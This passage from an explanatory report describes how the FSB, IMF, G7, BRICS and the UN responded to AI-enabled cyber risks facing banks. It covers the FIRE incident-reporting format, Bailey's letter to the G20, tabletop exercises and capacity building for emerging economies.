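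Banks can save time by warning one another directly, through membership bodies such as the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Computers can pass on the traces of an attack within minutes. But a bank has to be a member, and it needs someone who can tell which of the day's many warnings apply to its systems.

### FIRE, a common form for reporting incidents

The FSB has tried to make incident reporting forms compatible. In October 2021 it argued that more uniform reporting would help authorities monitor incidents, supervise banks and share information across borders. After further work for the G20, it published the final version of its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025.

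FIRE is a standard set of items that a firm fills in about a cyberattack or another operational failure, such as a software error that stops payments. The FSB's *Information Exchange* page lists an accompanying technical package with a data model, a taxonomy in XBRL (a computer-readable language for business reports) and rules for checking entries. With such rules, a computer could reject a report that gives an outage an end time earlier than its start time.

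The format spares a bank that operates in ten countries from describing the same attack in ten ways. The FSB (2025) designed it to work alongside existing systems, and authorities can introduce it in phases. Service providers and organisations outside finance can also use it (Regulation Tomorrow), so a company like C-Edge could report an attack in the same terms as its client banks.

A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes finalised format for FIRE framework* (2025) notes that national regulators can decide how much of the format to use, if any, and describes it as a foundation for countries that have no standard form. EMDEs without a reporting regime could therefore start with FIRE without replacing anything, while richer countries have more existing forms and databases to adapt.

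Common reporting forms make it much easier to spot an attack on a shared supplier. If supervisors in three countries each receive one report naming the same settlement vendor, none of them has much reason to suspect a pattern. If they combine the reports and the vendor's name appears in the same field of each, a simple search will find all three. Adrian and colleagues wanted reporting to support this kind of analysis.

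Even with a common reporting form, authorities have to decide which incidents banks must report and how soon. If one country requires a report after a two-hour outage and another only after a day-long one, their totals will be very different. That is presumably why Adrian and colleagues asked for consistent reporting thresholds as well as common definitions. A common form also doesn't give a supervisor the legal right to send reports abroad, or make the foreign recipient more trustworthy.

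Incident reporting also poses a practical problem for small banks. The Bank for International Settlements' *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026) describes incident reports as one of the main ways authorities track disruptions at the firms they oversee. A bank can fill in a report properly only if it knows what happened, so one that keeps poor records of activity on its network may leave the most useful items blank.

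### Georgieva's appeal to richer countries

A single world organisation could set one form and one set of rules for all countries. According to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, Georgieva told journalists in Brussels in June 2026 that no world cybersecurity organisation exists and that one was hard to imagine in the current geopolitical environment. Such a body would be hard to create because it might have to hold details of unrepaired flaws in its members' systems, and some of those members would be attacking one another.

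She appealed instead to advanced economies, which she said "have to figure out a way to help the developing world". Her reason was again self-interested: "If there is a big weakness, it will be utilized." This was much firmer than the "may be" of the May warning, and it revived the idea that attackers look for weak places.

Georgieva also told governments that "patching costs money" and that they should make sure they have fiscal space, meaning room in the budget to spend more without endangering public finances. Private banks normally pay for their own patches, so her advice matters most for what the state funds, such as the government's own computer systems and, in some countries, the supervisor's staff.

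A $10 million programme may look small beside a national budget. It would take 0.5 per cent of the imagined country's $2 billion annual revenue. But the finance minister has to find the money every year, and a programme that works produces nothing voters can see. In The Next Web's view, even eurozone governments would find the advice hard to accept, with the IMF expecting growth of only 0.9 per cent there in 2026. Governments that pay more to borrow would find it harder still.

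### Requests to central banks and the G20

Officials repeated the call for cooperation over the summer but gave few details of who would do what. On 23 July, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) listed deeper cooperation on operational resilience and cyber defence as one of three priorities. Adrian wanted authorities to share more information about threats and defences, and to test the whole financial system with exercises that include AI-enabled attacks.

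Adrian offered the IMF's help through economic monitoring, financial-sector assessments and capacity development, all of which the IMF already provided. He also noted that supervisors need expertise to manage their own AI tools and that this expertise is scarce, especially in emerging markets. A small central bank that agreed with him would still have to find partners willing to share information with it.

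Bailey, as the FSB's chair, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers shortly before they met in Asheville, North Carolina, and the FSB made his letter public on 31 August. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned of the risks from the most advanced AI models and of a possible disorderly fall in markets. According to Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, Bailey told ministers in the two-page letter that these AI risks "will not respect national borders".

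Bailey asked governments to make sure companies release and deploy advanced models safely. He wrote that many countries lack the protocols to do this, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*. He also warned that faster patching can cause failures if banks don't have time to test the changes. That is a serious objection to simply demanding shorter deadlines from a bank with one technician.

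Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as quoted in CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*. He also said they should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on machines with no software installed. A bank needs clean backups, spare equipment and skilled staff to do that. The FSB (2026) summary of his letter does not mention help for banks or countries that lack them.

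The FSB promised little in return, saying it was "looking at what steps it can take" within its mandate. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey said the FSB was also examining how financial firms could safely use advanced models for defence. That work could help EMDE banks if it produces guidance they can afford to follow. The Next Web pointed out that the FSB can't compel anyone, so the letter's effect depends on how finance ministries respond.

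The IMF is a member of the FSB, so agreement between them about AI-driven cyber risk is weaker evidence than it seems. The IMF also did not rank that risk against others in May, although The Next Web found it significant that the two bodies had independently put it at the top of their lists. Bailey's letter warned of what might happen. When he wrote it, software makers were issuing more patches, but Martin reported no sign yet of widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

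A less prominent FSB decision may matter more to poorer countries. The FSB (2026) appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, governor of the Saudi Central Bank, to advise on how its regional groups could contribute more to its work. Those groups connect the FSB to about 70 jurisdictions that aren't members. The appointment could give those jurisdictions' central banks more influence over the rules and a better chance of hearing about threats, though it isn't specifically about cyber risk.

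### Separate exercises for the G7 and BRICS

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has already tested its members' response to a large attack spanning several of their jurisdictions. Its Cyber Expert Group completed the simulation on 18 May, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). That was only 11 days after the May warning, so the group had almost certainly planned it earlier.

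On 16 October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. She spoke the day after G7 ministers and governors met in Bangkok. EconoTimes reported on 17 October that officials had set no date for the exercises.

No EMDE belongs to the G7, but the G7's exercises can still help banks in EMDEs indirectly. For instance, officials might discover that nobody knows how to reach a cloud provider at night and fix the problem for all the provider's customers. Much of the benefit, however, goes to the participants, who learn whom to call and how much they can say. The G7 could invite a few central banks from poorer countries at little cost, or publish a version of the scenario for them to run themselves.

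Finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS countries announced the launch of a BRICS Centre for Central Bank Capacity Building at a meeting in Mumbai that ended on 10 September, according to Aletihad's *CBUAE participates in 2nd BRICS Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026). Central Banking's *Fintech* page says the centre will focus on sustainable finance, cybersecurity and AI. BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted other countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The IMF classes all of its members as EMDEs.

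The centre is the only new institution among the responses, and two of its three subjects are the ones the IMF was worried about. Its announcement does not guarantee that anyone will be trained, and its effect will depend on its budget and teachers, and on whether it admits officials from countries outside BRICS. If it does, a central bank that distrusts Washington, or has waited a long time for an IMF mission, would have another source of training.

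BRICS central banks had a way to share information before the May warning. The Bank of Russia listed developing a BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel among the group's areas of cooperation during Russia's 2024 presidency. The other members supported its proposal for annual joint cybersecurity drills. Bank Indonesia has also stressed the importance of cooperation on cyber risk. These statements don't show how often or how quickly members warn one another.

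A channel among large EMDEs could help where G7 arrangements don't reach. But India and China are rivals, and neither may want to tell the other about a weakness in its payment system. The smallest countries, such as Lesotho, are outside both the G7 and BRICS, though Lesotho's neighbour South Africa is in BRICS and could pass warnings on.

### The United Nations and the Annual Meetings

All countries can take part in cyber discussions at the United Nations, where a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, gives an account of the week. (The institute drafted it with AI tools and warns that it may contain errors.)

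Delegates named finance among the sectors under threat. France, Japan and Brazil were among those who described AI as a "force multiplier" that automates the search for flaws and lets attackers with fewer resources take part. This is close to the IMF's argument in May, but here Brazil, an EMDE, is among the countries making it. Other speakers were more worried about ransomware, which several called the most acute and financially damaging threat.

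The forum has two groups for more detailed work, each led by a rich country and an EMDE. Australia and Egypt lead the one on new threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on the basic capacities countries need to protect it. Delegates also discussed a directory of official contacts, which could help officials find the right person to call, but it would help a central bank only if that person knew whom to contact at the banks.

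The groups had hardly begun work by the autumn, and in mid-November the chair was still circulating questions to prepare for their meetings. In July, states had also argued over who should appoint the group leaders and which outside organisations could attend. Some governments objected to accrediting several organisations, and others complained that these objections kept out useful expertise. UNIDIR recorded a request to turn the discussion of threats into practical work and link it to capacity building.

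The IMF and the World Bank held their Annual Meetings in Bangkok in October. The IMF named cyberattacks as one of three growing risks in its stability report that month. But the G-24, which coordinates developing countries' positions on international money and finance, focused mainly on borrowing costs and debt at its press briefing, as Daly (2026) reported in *G-24 Urges Inclusive Growth and Debt Reform at Bangkok Meetings*.

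The G-24's chairman, Nigerian finance minister Taiwo Oyedele, said that adopting AI without proper regulation could raise both growth and unemployment. Daly reported nothing about cyber risk, but this is only weak evidence that ministers gave it little attention. They may have raised it in their written communiqué, which normally covers more than a briefing does.

The G-24's priorities are also relevant to Georgieva's advice about fiscal space. Iyabo Masha, director of the group's secretariat, said that debt restructuring had become more robust since Sri Lanka's but that debt still constrained growth. A finance minister negotiating with creditors must fund software patches from the same budget as debt payments.
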